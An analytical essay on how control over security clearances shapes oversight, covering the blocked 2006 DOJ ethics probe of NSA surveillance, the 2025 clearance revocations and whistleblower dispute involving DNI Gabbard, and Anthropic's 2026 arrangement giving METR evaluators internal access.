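On January 9, 2006, Representative Maurice Hinchey and three other House Democrats asked the office to investigate the department's part in the surveillance program. Its head, H. Marshall Jarrett, opened an inquiry and began requesting clearances that month. On May 9 he learned that the requests had been denied. "Without these clearances, we cannot investigate this matter," he told Hinchey in a letter quoted in Government Executive's *Investigators denied clearances for probe of eavesdropping program*.

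This had never happened to the office before. In a memorandum quoted by the Lawrence Journal-World's *Atty. Gen.: Bush blocked wiretap probe*, Jarrett wrote that in 31 years the office had seen information "classified at the highest levels" and that nobody had prevented it from pursuing an investigation. Michael Shaheen, who ran the office until 1997, also said his staff had never been refused a clearance.

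Two senior officials told Government Executive that Jarrett's investigators wanted only what the department's lawyers had received or written when they approved the program, such as legal opinions and internal messages. The opinions described NSA activities, so the investigators would have learned secrets, but neither the NSA nor any other agency would have had to hand over anything new.

### Who refused, and why

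For two months the public did not know who had refused the clearances. JURIST's *DOJ drops internal probe into domestic spying role after NSA denies clearance* named the NSA, a natural guess, since the agency that runs a secret program usually decides who gets access to it. Spokesmen for the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence referred reporters to Attorney General Gonzales, who would not discuss it.

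On July 18, Gonzales answered Senator Arlen Specter, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee. He testified that the President made all "non-operational" decisions about access to the program, according to the transcript in the committee's *Department of Justice Oversight* (2007). In a letter to Specter, he wrote that Bush's reason was that secrecy required "a strict limit" on how many people had access for non-operational purposes. Every additional clearance, he wrote, increased the risk to national security.

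Most of the people who might check the program counted as "non-operational," and Hayden, then the NSA's director, needed White House approval to admit them. They included members of Congress, judges and the NSA's own inspector general, according to the classified report by the Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI (2009), which the government released with deletions in 2015. For operational staff at the NSA, the FBI and the CIA, Hayden eventually let the program's manager approve access. The NSA's inspector general did not learn of the program until August 2002, ten months after it began. The NSA's general counsel at the time said the President would not allow the inspector general to be told sooner, though Hayden also thought it inappropriate to tell him before operations had stabilized.

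Some limit on numbers was reasonable, since almost any official with a review function could claim an interest in the program. But the White House had recently admitted many people who did not operate it:

- The remaining judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court learned of it in January 2006.
- By July, officials had briefed every member of both intelligence committees.
- Lawyers in the Justice Department's Criminal Division had clearances to consider possible prosecutions.
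- Many lawyers in its Civil Division had clearances to defend lawsuits. By July the department had claimed the state secrets privilege in at least 19 cases challenging the program, according to Senator Patrick Leahy.

Clearing a few ethics investigators in addition to these groups would have added very little risk. Specter said the contrast raised "the obvious question" of whether the administration had an interest in preventing the inquiry. The White House was not refusing all scrutiny, since the judges and the committee members were overseers too. But it needed the court to keep approving warrants, Congress to pass a surveillance law and the Civil Division to win its cases, whereas it needed nothing from Jarrett.

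Gonzales also had a personal stake. As White House counsel in March 2004, he had asked the department to confirm that Yoo's legal opinions covered the program, and its lawyers had concluded that they did not. According to a National Journal report recounted by HuffPost, Gonzales kept advising Bush on whether to let the inquiry proceed after learning that his own conduct would be a central subject. The inquiry closed shortly after Jarrett told his superiors that he wanted to interview two senior lawyers who had clashed with Gonzales. The timing does not prove that his plan to interview them was the reason, because the clearance requests had been pending since January. But Gonzales should not have been advising Bush on the matter, whatever Bush's reasons were.

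Gonzales later told the Inspectors General that one benefit of having the Attorney General certify the program was political, because the certification would be useful if Congress or an inspector general ever reviewed the program. The White House had therefore valued the department's approval partly for this reason, but it then kept a reviewer from finding out how the department had come to give it.

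Bush's decision was probably lawful, since *Egan* strongly supports the President's control over access to secrets within the executive branch. But Blackmun was mainly concerned about the risk of leaks, and nobody claimed that Jarrett's investigators might leak.

### Did the office have jurisdiction?

Hinchey introduced a resolution asking the administration for documents about the refusal. In June 2006 the House Judiciary Committee recommended, without holding a hearing, that the House reject it. The House Judiciary Committee's *House Report 109-528* (2006) contains the fullest defense of the refusal:

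1. A clearance entitles people only to the information they need for their work.
2. The Office of Professional Responsibility investigates lawyers' misconduct. It does not judge whether a Defense Department program is constitutional.
3. So its investigators had no need to know about the program.

The committee said it was "arguable" that the office had no basis to investigate, and that officials "may" have refused the clearances for that reason. Three weeks later Gonzales gave a different reason, the limit on how many people could be cleared.

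The first step is correct, but the second misdescribes the inquiry. According to the committee's own report, the office's jurisdiction covers misconduct by lawyers exercising their authority to "investigate, litigate, or provide legal advice", and Yoo's opinions were legal advice. In January, another member of Congress had asked Glenn Fine, the department's inspector general, to investigate Gonzales's role. Fine replied that lawyers' advice on the legality of the surveillance fell within the ethics office's jurisdiction, and he forwarded the request there.

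Gonzales had described the inquiry in much the same way. In a letter of February 17, released with other correspondence from the Senate Judiciary Committee (2006), he told Senator Charles Schumer that it concerned "the role of Department attorneys" in authorizing and overseeing the program, and compliance with FISA. He did not suggest that the office was exceeding its authority. He was responding to a charge that he had concealed the inquiry from Schumer, and his defense was that it concerned the lawyers, not abuses by the NSA.

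The committee was right that an ethics office should not decide whether the program as a whole was legal. Hinchey had asked about that as well as the lawyers' conduct, and Jarrett's letter opening the inquiry repeated the question of whether the surveillance was "permissible under existing law". But Gonzales could have told Jarrett to leave that question out and let him examine the lawyers' conduct. Even the narrower inquiry would have required access to the program, because nobody can tell whether a lawyer described an activity accurately without knowing what the activity was.

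The committee also noted that the Defense Department had directed members of Congress to the NSA's inspector general. He could check whether the NSA was following the President's orders, but it was not his job to judge the Justice Department's lawyers. Gonzales said that Fine was the right person to investigate whether department officials had acted lawfully, although Fine had already sent the matter to Jarrett. Specter wrote to Gonzales in May that apparently "no one in the Department" could review the professional conduct of its national security lawyers.

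That November, Fine opened his own inquiry, which examined how the department handled information from the program (Media Matters, *AP article on new DOJ probe of domestic spying program*, 2006).

### The inquiry reopens

Gonzales's successor, Michael Mukasey, took office in November 2007. Four days later, officials said Bush had reversed himself and approved the clearances, Shane (2007) reported in *Bush Allows Clearances for N.S.A. Inquiry*. Jarrett wrote to Hinchey that his office was "now able to proceed with our investigation", according to The New York Sun's *Justice Restarts Inquiry Into Spying Program*. The inquiry had been closed for 18 months.

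The White House and the Justice Department would not say whether Mukasey had pressed Bush to change his mind. emptywheel's *They're Not Telling* (2007) inferred that he had, since Bush would have wanted credit if he had acted on his own. That is a guess, but it fits the timing, because the change came in Mukasey's first week. An investigator's access may also have seemed less risky by November, because the NSA had moved the program's activities under orders from the surveillance court by January 2007, but this would not explain why the change came that week.

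The reopened inquiry would examine whether the department's lawyers had been candid with the court and had given their client competent advice, according to a department spokesperson quoted in emptywheel's *Coming After John Yoo* (2007). Officials thought the inquiry was unlikely to address whether the program itself was legal. The department was now separating the lawyers' conduct from the program's legality, a distinction that would have answered the House committee's objection in 2006.

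In 2008 Congress ordered Fine to include the inquiry's findings in his own review of the program. When he and the other Inspectors General reported in July 2009, the ethics office was still examining whether the first legal opinions had violated professional standards, so there were no findings to include. No final report from the inquiry appears to be public.

Fine's review gives some idea of what Jarrett might have learned in 2006. The Office of Legal Counsel normally put its opinions through rigorous peer review, but Yoo had no colleague there who could check his. His superior, Jay Bybee, told investigators that even he learned of the work from the press. The White House had created these conditions, which make competent advice hard to produce. Attorney General John Ashcroft had asked the White House to clear his deputy, Larry Thompson, for the program, but it never did.

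The delay also made discipline less likely. Gonzales was still running the department in early 2006, but by the time the investigators got their clearances, he, Ashcroft and Yoo had all left.

### One judge on the surveillance court

The question about candor to the court presumably referred to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges decide the government's applications for warrants under FISA. Only the government appears before them, so they depend heavily on what its lawyers disclose. No judge on the court knew about the NSA program until January 2002. From then until January 2006, the only sitting judge who knew was the presiding judge, Royce Lamberth at first and Colleen Kollar-Kotelly from May 2002.

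The program affected ordinary warrant applications because the NSA passed its leads to the FBI. The Inspectors General's classified report describes the procedure that the department and the presiding judges worked out, known as "scrubbing". Suppose the NSA's call records connected a telephone number in Ohio to a suspected member of al-Qaeda. By 2004 the case might have gone like this:

1. The NSA gives the number to the FBI. FBI headquarters sends it to a field office without revealing the source, and tells agents to use it only as a lead.
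2. The agents investigate and decide to ask for a warrant.
3. Justice Department lawyers list every fact in the draft application that came from the NSA, and every number it targets. The NSA identifies which of these are connected to the program.
4. The lawyers remove any information that came from the program. If this weakens the case for the warrant, they warn Kollar-Kotelly.
5. The number can stay in the application only if the FBI had an independent reason to be interested in it, or would inevitably have found it through normal investigation.

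Kollar-Kotelly could ask how the agents had come across the number, but another judge would have seen an ordinary investigation, with no sign that it had begun with surveillance no court had approved. That judge would not have known that the lawyers had removed anything, or that the NSA might already be intercepting the same person's calls without a warrant, and could not have asked whether the FBI's reason was really independent.

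For more than two years this problem arose less often, because the presiding judge handled the affected applications personally. Kollar-Kotelly asked the government to clear more judges, without success. In November 2004 she decided that other judges could rule on scrubbed terrorism applications based on the information left in them.

Her decision is the best argument that the other judges did not need to know. If the remaining facts justify a warrant, it may not matter what the lawyers took out. But this assumes that they took out everything they should have, and that nothing they left in depended on the removed material. Judges would normally want to decide that for themselves, but these judges did not know the question existed. Kollar-Kotelly knew, but she generally accepted the department's account of where a lead had come from.

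Even her access was limited. When she asked about the extent of the President's power to conduct warrantless surveillance, the department prepared a letter signed by Yoo that gave a broad overview of the legal authority without analyzing the program's details. She read it at the White House and could not keep a copy.

Secrecy also affected the lawyers who prepared the applications. James Baker, who headed the department's intelligence office, learned of the program only after noticing "strange, unattributed" language. Until March 2004 he was the only person in his office who knew about it. He had to ask colleagues to change their applications without telling them why, and he told them they did not have to sign anything they were uncomfortable with. The department had to reassign some terrorism cases as a result.

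Fine found no case in which scrubbing had prevented the government from getting a warrant. He still concluded that the White House should have given more judges and more of Baker's staff access to the program once it began to affect the court's work. Keeping them out had put the department's relationship with the court at risk and left a few people with too much work.

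## Revoked clearances and a delayed complaint, 2025–2026

In 2006 President Bush stopped an inquiry by refusing clearances. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, President Trump's Director of National Intelligence, revoked the clearances of 37 people, including at least two congressional aides. Gabbard was also the subject of a whistleblower's complaint that took more than eight months to reach any member of Congress. By law, the whistleblower had to wait for Gabbard's instructions on how to deliver it.

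### The 37 revocations

Gabbard announced the revocations on August 19 and published a memo listing the names. She wrote that the people on the list had done some or all of four things: politicized or weaponized intelligence, failed to safeguard classified information, failed to meet professional standards of analysis, or engaged in other conduct "detrimental to the trust and confidence" that access requires. She did not say who had done what. House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2025) quoted these grounds in a letter to her. They had received the memo only after it was public.

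Miller, Nakashima and Strobel spoke to several people on the list for *Continuing purge, Gabbard revokes security clearances of 37 current, former officials*. Charles Kupchan, who had advised President Obama on Europe, said he had "no clue whatsoever" why he was on it, and nobody had warned him or asked for his side. Mark Feierstein, who had worked on Latin America for three Democratic administrations, had not held a clearance since 2021.

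More than two dozen of the 37 had signed a 2019 letter supporting the impeachment inquiry into Trump. Three weeks before Gabbard's announcement, the activist Laura Loomer had posted the letter and called for signers to lose their clearances. Others among the 37 had worked on the 2017 intelligence assessment of Russia's interference in the 2016 election, which Gabbard was trying to discredit. This overlap does not prove her motive, but she gave no individual reasons that might explain it otherwise.

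Alexa Henning, a Gabbard aide, answered that people who "politicize and weaponize intelligence for partisan purposes" should not hold clearances. The principle is reasonable, because an official who would distort intelligence to help a party might also leak it for the same reason. But applying it requires evidence about each person, and Axios' *Trump administration revokes security clearances of 37 U.S. officials* found none in the memo or in Gabbard's post announcing it. Of Gabbard's four grounds, only the failure to safeguard information is directly about keeping secrets, the kind of judgment the Supreme Court deferred to in *Egan*.

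How much the decision hurt people depended on their jobs. In Axios' *Own goal* (2025), a senior intelligence official said that a clearance "gives you only the ability to see new material" and argued that people who had lost theirs could still testify about what they already knew. A retired official might hardly notice the loss. But Vinh Nguyen, who led the National Security Agency's work on artificial intelligence, needed to see new material every day, and so does an aide who reviews secret documents for a senator.

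### The aides in Congress

One of the two aides was Maher Bitar, national security adviser to Senator Adam Schiff of California. Bitar had worked for Schiff on the House Intelligence Committee during Trump's first impeachment and later handled intelligence matters at President Biden's National Security Council. Loomer had complained about his clearance in particular, according to The Hill's *Gabbard strips security clearances of 37 intelligence officials*.

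An unnamed U.S. official told Miller and colleagues that revoking a Senate aide's clearance "gets very close to, if not over, the line" of impeding congressional oversight. This objection depends on why the clearance was revoked, not only on who revoked it, because Congress has let executive agencies judge its aides' eligibility for decades. If Bitar had mishandled secrets at the White House, Gabbard would have been doing what agencies ordinarily do. If she acted because of his work on the impeachment, she was penalizing him for something he did for Congress, and other aides who investigate a President would have to expect the same. Her memo is consistent with either reason, so Schiff couldn't tell from it whether his adviser was a security risk.

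Schiff could keep Bitar on his staff, but he would need another cleared aide to read classified material for him.

The revocations may also affect what intelligence officers tell Congress. Shelby Pierson, another official on the list, had told lawmakers in February 2020 that Russia had "developed a preference" for Trump in that year's election. Whatever Gabbard's reason for including her, a colleague preparing an unwelcome briefing might remember that she was on the list. Curlee (2026) argued in *What They Want to Hear* that intelligence officers were learning from firings and revocations that their jobs were safe only if they kept quiet.

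All 12 Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee wrote to Gabbard on September 8, asking what evidence she had against each person, who had directed the investigations, whether she had followed established procedures, and whether anyone had received notice or a chance to appeal. They requested answers by September 19 but, as the minority, could not compel them. No reply appears to be public, and there is no public sign that Bitar or the other aide has regained access or gone to court.

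### Zaid's lawsuit and the Warner–Collins bill

Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents intelligence officers and whistleblowers, is not one of the 37, but his lawsuit is the most relevant to them. The Trump administration revoked his clearance in March 2025. He sued, and in December a federal district judge, Amir Ali, ordered the government to restore it while the case continued.

The main legal question is whether *Egan* prevents courts from hearing such a case. In a brief supporting Zaid, released by the ACLU of D.C. (2026), lawyers argued that it does not, and that the President had unconstitutionally punished Zaid for representing whistleblowers. The argument separates two questions that *Egan* is often taken to combine: whether Zaid can keep a secret, which a judge might be badly placed to decide, and whether an official acted out of retaliation, which judges regularly decide. If Zaid wins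 on this point, an aide such as Bitar could try the same argument, though he would have to prove a motive that Gabbard has not stated.

A bill before Congress addressed the problem. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Senator Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, announced it more than two months before Gabbard's memo, in *Warner & Collins Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Establish Transparent Standards* (2025), published by Warner's office. They had first introduced it in 2019, according to MeriTalk. The bill would forbid agencies to revoke a clearance because of someone's political views or in retaliation. Agencies would have to publish their procedures and follow only those, and people who lost a clearance could appeal to an independent three-member panel within the agency.

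The bill would help congressional aides less than other people. As summarized in PolicyRisk's *S1959*, it covers mainly current and former agency workers whose jobs require access. Bitar might qualify because of his White House post, but an aide who had only ever worked in Congress might not. The higher appeal would go to a panel under the Director of National Intelligence, who sets clearance policy for the whole government as Security Executive Agent. People on Gabbard's list could therefore have ended up appealing to a panel under her authority.

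The bill was still in the Senate Intelligence Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 1959 (119th)*. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### How an intelligence whistleblower reaches Congress

Intelligence employees who want to report wrongdoing to Congress can't simply send it a secret document. Section 3033 of Title 50, in the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, provides a procedure that goes through an inspector general with authority over all 18 intelligence agencies:

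1. The employee reports an "urgent concern" to the inspector general in writing. The term covers serious abuses, violations of law and similar problems in running an intelligence activity, but not disagreements about policy.
2. The inspector general decides whether the complaint meets that definition. Congress made this the inspector general's decision alone in the intelligence act for fiscal year 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service.
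3. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
4. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who must forward it to the intelligence committees within seven days.
5. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may still take it to either committee directly. The employee must first notify the Director, through the inspector general, and then obtain and follow the Director's instructions on how to contact the committees "in accordance with appropriate security practices".

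So a credible complaint should reach the committees within 21 days. The Director has no deadline in step 5 and no stated power to refuse, but not answering has the same effect as refusing. Meanwhile, the employee may tell Congress that the complaint exists.

The statute also does not provide for a complaint about the Director, even though the Director controls the instructions that the person complaining needs.

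### The complaint about Gabbard

The whistleblower worked for an intelligence agency and remains anonymous. The complaint alleged that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified report for political purposes, and that an agency's lawyers had failed to tell the Justice Department about a possible crime, also for political reasons. News reports differ on whether the lawyers were the NSA's or Gabbard's.

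According to CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*, the complaint describes an NSA intercept in which two foreign nationals discussed a person close to Trump. Andrew Bakaj, the whistleblower's lawyer, said his client alleged that Gabbard took a paper copy to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and told the NSA to send the details only to her instead of distributing them as usual. An intelligence official told CBS that analysts could not tell whether the conversation was gossip or deliberate misinformation. That uncertainty would be a good reason not to circulate the intercept widely.

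Bakaj works for Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit legal group. He and Zaid, who also represents the whistleblower, describe the events in the group's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), a letter to Gabbard's general counsel, Jack Dever. The whistleblower filed one page in mid-April 2025, leaving out compartmented information because it was unclear who in the inspector general's office might read it. Investigators then asked for the evidence, and the whistleblower completed the filing on May 21.

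In between, on May 9, Gabbard had placed one of her advisers, Dennis Kirk, in the inspector general's office, where he still reported to her. Her press secretary said Kirk had found evidence of deliberate politicization there. The lawyers do not claim he handled the complaint, but his presence makes the whistleblower's caution about the first filing easier to understand.

Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, finished her review on June 4. She concluded that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but she could not determine whether they appeared credible. When the whistleblower learned this on June 6, they gave notice that they would go to Congress. That same day, Johnson's counsel asked Gabbard's office for the instructions.

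On June 9 Johnson received new evidence and revised her finding. She now found that the first allegation did not appear credible, and she still could not assess the second. Her office closed the matter that month without telling the whistleblower about the revision. Johnson's successor, Christopher Fox, later wrote in a letter that the revision had "no legal effect" on the whistleblower's right to go to Congress. The office kept asking Gabbard's staff for the instructions at least once a month.

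### Why did it take until February?

Fox, a former Gabbard aide, became inspector general on October 16. The Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’* describes a letter to Congress dated February 2, 2026, in which he blamed the delay on the complaint's complicated classification, the government shutdown that autumn and the change of inspectors general. He raised the missing instructions with Gabbard on December 4. She said her previous acting general counsel had never told her she had to provide any. She approved the delivery to Congress on January 30.

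These reasons explain only part of the delay. The shutdown lasted 43 days, but the request had been pending for nearly eight months. The classification was difficult, since Fox called the underlying report the most sensitive his office had ever received with an urgent complaint. But he also wrote that the agency behind the report had longstanding guidance for such material, which ordinarily limited it to oral briefings for the Gang of Eight. Gabbard's office could have started from that guidance in June. Fox eventually carried the complaint to the eight by hand, as his office had done with one complaint in 2020.

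Gabbard may be telling the truth about her lawyer. Newsday reported that she said she knew of the complaint in June and thought the matter had ended when Johnson found it not credible. She could have known about the complaint without knowing that its author was waiting for instructions. If so, she did not deliberately hold it up before December, although her office did. She knew from December 4 that the author was waiting, and the approval took another eight weeks.

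Warner told reporters that the law required delivery within 21 days and called the delay an effort "to bury this whistleblower complaint" (Klepper, 2026, *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took*). Gabbard replied that the 21-day rule applies only to complaints that an inspector general finds both urgent and credible. She was right that the rule didn't apply, because Johnson never found this complaint credible. But her answer doesn't address the instructions, which the whistleblower needed because Johnson had not found the complaint credible.

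Gabbard also called it "a blatant lie" that she had hidden the complaint in a safe, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*. She said she had never possessed it and had first seen it about two weeks earlier, when she reviewed it to give the security guidance. She said the inspector general had to keep it in a safe because the whistleblower had put highly sensitive information in the complaint instead of only referring to it. The whistleblower's lawyers disputed this account of the filing, saying the original page contained nothing compartmented and investigators had asked for the rest.

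### What the eight members saw

Fox began showing the complaint to the Gang of Eight in early February. They saw a heavily redacted copy, could not take notes and had to return it after reading. The other members of the intelligence committees did not see it.

Dever maintained that this satisfied the duty to notify Congress. The lawyers answered that their client had a right to contact the committees, and their reading of the law is better. Section 3033 lets the employee go to "either or both of the congressional intelligence committees" and makes no exception for the Gang of Eight. Showing those eight members a document also does not let the whistleblower explain it or correct a misreading. The lawyers said their client understood the complaint differently from how Fox had described it to Congress.

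In Dever's defense, the Gang of Eight usually hears about such reports only orally, so even a redacted written complaint gave them more than usual.

Bakaj had himself asked Gabbard for access in Whistleblower Aid's *Notice of Intent to Contact Congressional Intelligence Committees* (2026), sent on February 3. He wrote that he was eligible for Top Secret information and that agencies had routinely read him in when he represented whistleblowers. He also wrote that if he received no instructions by February 6, he would offer the committees an unclassified briefing.

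Dever's reply arrived on the morning of February 9. He wrote that "the law does not provide a timeline for provision of security guidance" and warned that Bakaj or the whistleblower could face criminal charges if they revealed secrets during a briefing. He added that the complaint's high classification made accidental disclosure more likely. That risk was real, but it was also a reason to read Bakaj in, because a lawyer who does not know which details are secret will find it hard to avoid them or to stop a client from mentioning them.

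The same day, Bakaj asked the committees, in Whistleblower Aid's *Matter Concerning Highly Sensitive Intelligence Community Whistleblower Disclosure* (2026), to help him get the instructions. On February 11, he and Zaid told Dever that they might sue if the instructions did not come by February 13.

### The claim of executive privilege

After reading the complaint, members of the Gang of Eight asked for the intelligence report behind it. On February 13, Gabbard's office e-mailed Democratic staff that it could not provide an unredacted copy because executive privilege had been asserted over parts of the report, according to The New Republic's *Trump Team Locks Down Whistleblower Complaint Against Tulsi Gabbard*, which relied on The Wall Street Journal.

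Executive privilege was a different reason from the earlier ones. It is a President's claim to keep certain communications confidential, chiefly advice from close aides. It does not depend on whether the reader can keep a secret, so the eight members' access to the most sensitive intelligence did not help them.

Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wrote to Gabbard on February 24. They called the privilege claim unprecedented for this kind of report (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint*, 2026). They mentioned press accounts, which they could not confirm, that the foreigners had been discussing Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law. If the accounts were right, they argued, privilege could not apply because Kushner was not a senior administration official. They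 asked whether Trump himself had asserted the privilege and, if not, who had. They also wrote that the whistleblower still had no instructions.

Their argument is persuasive if the report contains only the intercepted conversation, since two foreigners talking to each other are not advising the President. AlterNet's *Trump’s DNI blocked whistleblower claims about her from lawmakers* reports that Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel who had not seen the complaint, also thought privilege was hard to justify for a conversation that included nobody in the White House. The privilege claim would be stronger for any passages about discussions inside the White House, but neither side has said publicly that the report contains such passages.

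Gabbard had written on February 7 that the inspector general had shared "the complaint and referenced intelligence" with members. Warner and Himes wrote that they had not received the report. Both accounts could be true if the complaint described the intelligence and the members saw part of that description.

### Was the complaint credible?

The two Republican chairmen rejected the complaint within days of seeing it. Senator Tom Cotton wrote that it looked like "just another effort by the president's critics" to undermine policies they disliked, and said that Gabbard's office had handled the material lawfully. Representative Rick Crawford called it an attempt to smear Gabbard and compared it to the complaint that had led to Trump's first impeachment. PBS's *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions* notes that Bakaj had also represented the whistleblower in that earlier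 case.

The chairmen had good support on the first allegation. Johnson had served as acting inspector general under Biden and had no obvious reason to protect Gabbard. Fox agreed with her, writing that the whistleblower could not have known why the distribution was limited and "offered no evidence beyond his/her own speculation". He added that there were many permissible reasons to limit such a report. He would probably not have called the complaint an urgent concern, but he felt bound by Johnson's decision.

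Under Fox's reasoning, most complaints about an official's motives would fail. An employee can usually see that a report went to fewer people than normal, but rarely why. An overseer might be able to find out by getting the official's messages or an interview under oath, neither of which the employee could get. Johnson relied on new evidence for her June 9 finding, but nobody has described it publicly, so outsiders can't judge how strong it was.

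Neither inspector general could assess whether the second allegation was credible, so Gabbard's statement that both had found the complaint not credible applied to only part of it. Warner said there were too many redactions for him to judge whether the complaint was credible or true, which was more careful than his accusation that Gabbard had tried to bury it. Bakaj doubted that Cotton could fairly have reached his conclusion from the same redacted copy.

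### Fox's own trouble getting records

In his *Statement for the Record* for a closed hearing on June 24, 2026, Fox (2026) told the House intelligence committee that his office faced "delay, deter, deny" tactics when investigating the agencies, because they controlled their own systems, staff and records. Section 3033 gives him direct access to all of these regardless of classification, but he wrote that the law is "merely ornamental" without enforcement.

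Fox gave an example from January, when he received an urgent complaint about another agency's investigation of employees in Gabbard's office. He asked several parts of that agency for their records. The agency's inspector general's office answered that it knew of no "responsive documents", although it had begun reviewing the same matter eight days earlier. Fox had to rule on the complaint on the fourteenth day, without being confident that his team had the evidence it needed.

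Under the statute, an urgent complaint that the inspector general finds credible within 14 days must reach the committees within another week. If the agencies are slow with their records and the inspector general can't decide, the whistleblower has to wait for the Director's instructions, which have no deadline. An agency can therefore delay a complaint about itself without breaking any time limit. There is no evidence that this happened to the complaint about Gabbard, but it also had to wait for the Director's instructions because Johnson first found that she could not tell whether it was credible.

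Fox's office received 52 urgent complaints in five fiscal years. Between October 2025 and March 2026 it received seven and sent none to Congress, according to the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026). Three did not meet the definition, two came from people ineligible to use the procedure, one was withdrawn, and one was still open. The report also warns that the office must often get records from units "closely associated with or even led by subjects" of an inquiry.

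Fox was asking Congress for his own criminal investigators, so he had a reason to stress the obstruction. But he was also an ally of the administration and a former aide to Gabbard, which makes his account of the agencies more credible than the same account from a Democrat. His statement did not mention the whistleblower complaint about her. Criminal investigators would not have helped that whistleblower much, because the whistleblower needed instructions from the Director.

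### The disputes at the end of 2026

Gabbard left office before either dispute was settled. By June 22 William Pulte, who also headed the Federal Housing Finance Agency, was acting Director. Warner and Himes (2026) wrote to him that day about reports that he planned to dismiss hundreds of employees, and reminded him to preserve all records of his actions. By October the Washington Examiner described Jay Clayton as Director. The duty to give the whistleblower instructions belongs to the office, so it passed to Gabbard's successors. Nothing made public since February appears to show that any of them has given the instructions, read Bakaj in or released the report.

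This may change after the elections of November 3, 2026, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Warner and Himes are in line to lead the intelligence committees in January 2027. As chairmen, they could hold hearings on the 37 revocations and seek subpoenas for the report, neither of which they could do from the minority. Himes could also refuse executive requests to withhold material from other members of his committee, a decision House rules now leave to the chair. In *After Good Faith*, Curlee (2026) urged the new Congress to demand answers about the administration's treatment of the intelligence agencies.

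Winning the chairmanships would not restore Bitar's clearance, because the executive branch would still decide who is eligible. The committees could call the whistleblower to testify, but Dever's warning about criminal charges would still give the whistleblower reason to want instructions first. If the administration again claimed executive privilege in response to a subpoena for the report, the committees would have to negotiate or go to court.

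## Anthropic and the evaluator METR

AI companies also hold secrets that affect public safety and choose which outsiders may see them. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems. Three weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could publish that conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

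### What METR's staff may see

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised the arrangement in a September essay that named METR as a possible evaluator. He compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, though a bank can't choose its supervisors.

Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. Anthropic would therefore show this information to evaluators, who would publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. Congress's intelligence committees similarly have a few people examine secrets on behalf of everyone else.

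The five decisions that control congressional clearances also arise between Anthropic and METR. Anthropic made the first, about eligibility, when it chose METR. Anthropic's stated criteria include expertise in testing advanced models and independence, which rules out evaluators who own equity in the company. An agency clearing a Senate aide asks only whether the aide can keep secrets, so Anthropic's criteria are better suited to choosing an overseer, although Anthropic also judges who meets them.

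The second decision is how many people to admit. Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic has thousands of employees, so the six can examine only a small part of what it does.

The third decision is what the six may see, and its terms are generous. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to Kanehiro Akinai's Japanese report on the announcement (2026). They should therefore be able to look for evidence themselves and find things nobody at Anthropic thought to mention. By contrast, the eight members of Congress who hear about the most sensitive covert actions have to rely on what officials tell them.

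Even with the same access as Anthropic's risk team, METR's staff might not learn that a restricted project existed if Anthropic kept it from that team. Whether Anthropic has to tell METR about such exclusions is therefore as important as how much they can normally see.

The fourth decision is what form the information comes out in. METR can publish its findings without a company veto, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions. The lack of a veto prevents the company from suppressing an unwelcome conclusion, though its value in practice depends on how narrow the redactions are.

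METR also restricts information internally, under a policy with six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about a developer's unreleased models, and they use codenames for the models. This lowers the risk of leaks, which is presumably one reason developers are willing to admit METR. It also means that many of METR's staff can't check their colleagues' reading of the evidence. The researchers who are admitted can at least consult each other and analyze the data, neither of which Senator Rockefeller could do after his briefing in 2003.

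### Who can end the access, and who pays?

The fifth decision is when to end access. A month before the announcement, the newsletter writer SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR had no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion." METR's staff would know that Anthropic could remove them if they caused trouble.

This is largely right. Amodei described the commitment as unilateral, and a company can usually withdraw a commitment it made unilaterally. Withdrawing it would be embarrassing, since Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But as Anthropic describes the pledge, the company could replace METR with an evaluator it found easier to work with and still keep the pledge. METR therefore has a reason to avoid needless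 conflict, even if nobody at Anthropic ever threatens it.

Money is less of a problem. METR says it relies on donations, has taken no funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use large numbers of free tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models. Gyges rightly objected that tokens are worth money, but METR could probably pay for much of its own usage, since its *Updates* page reports about $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR would find it much harder to replace access to unreleased models, which only the developer can grant.

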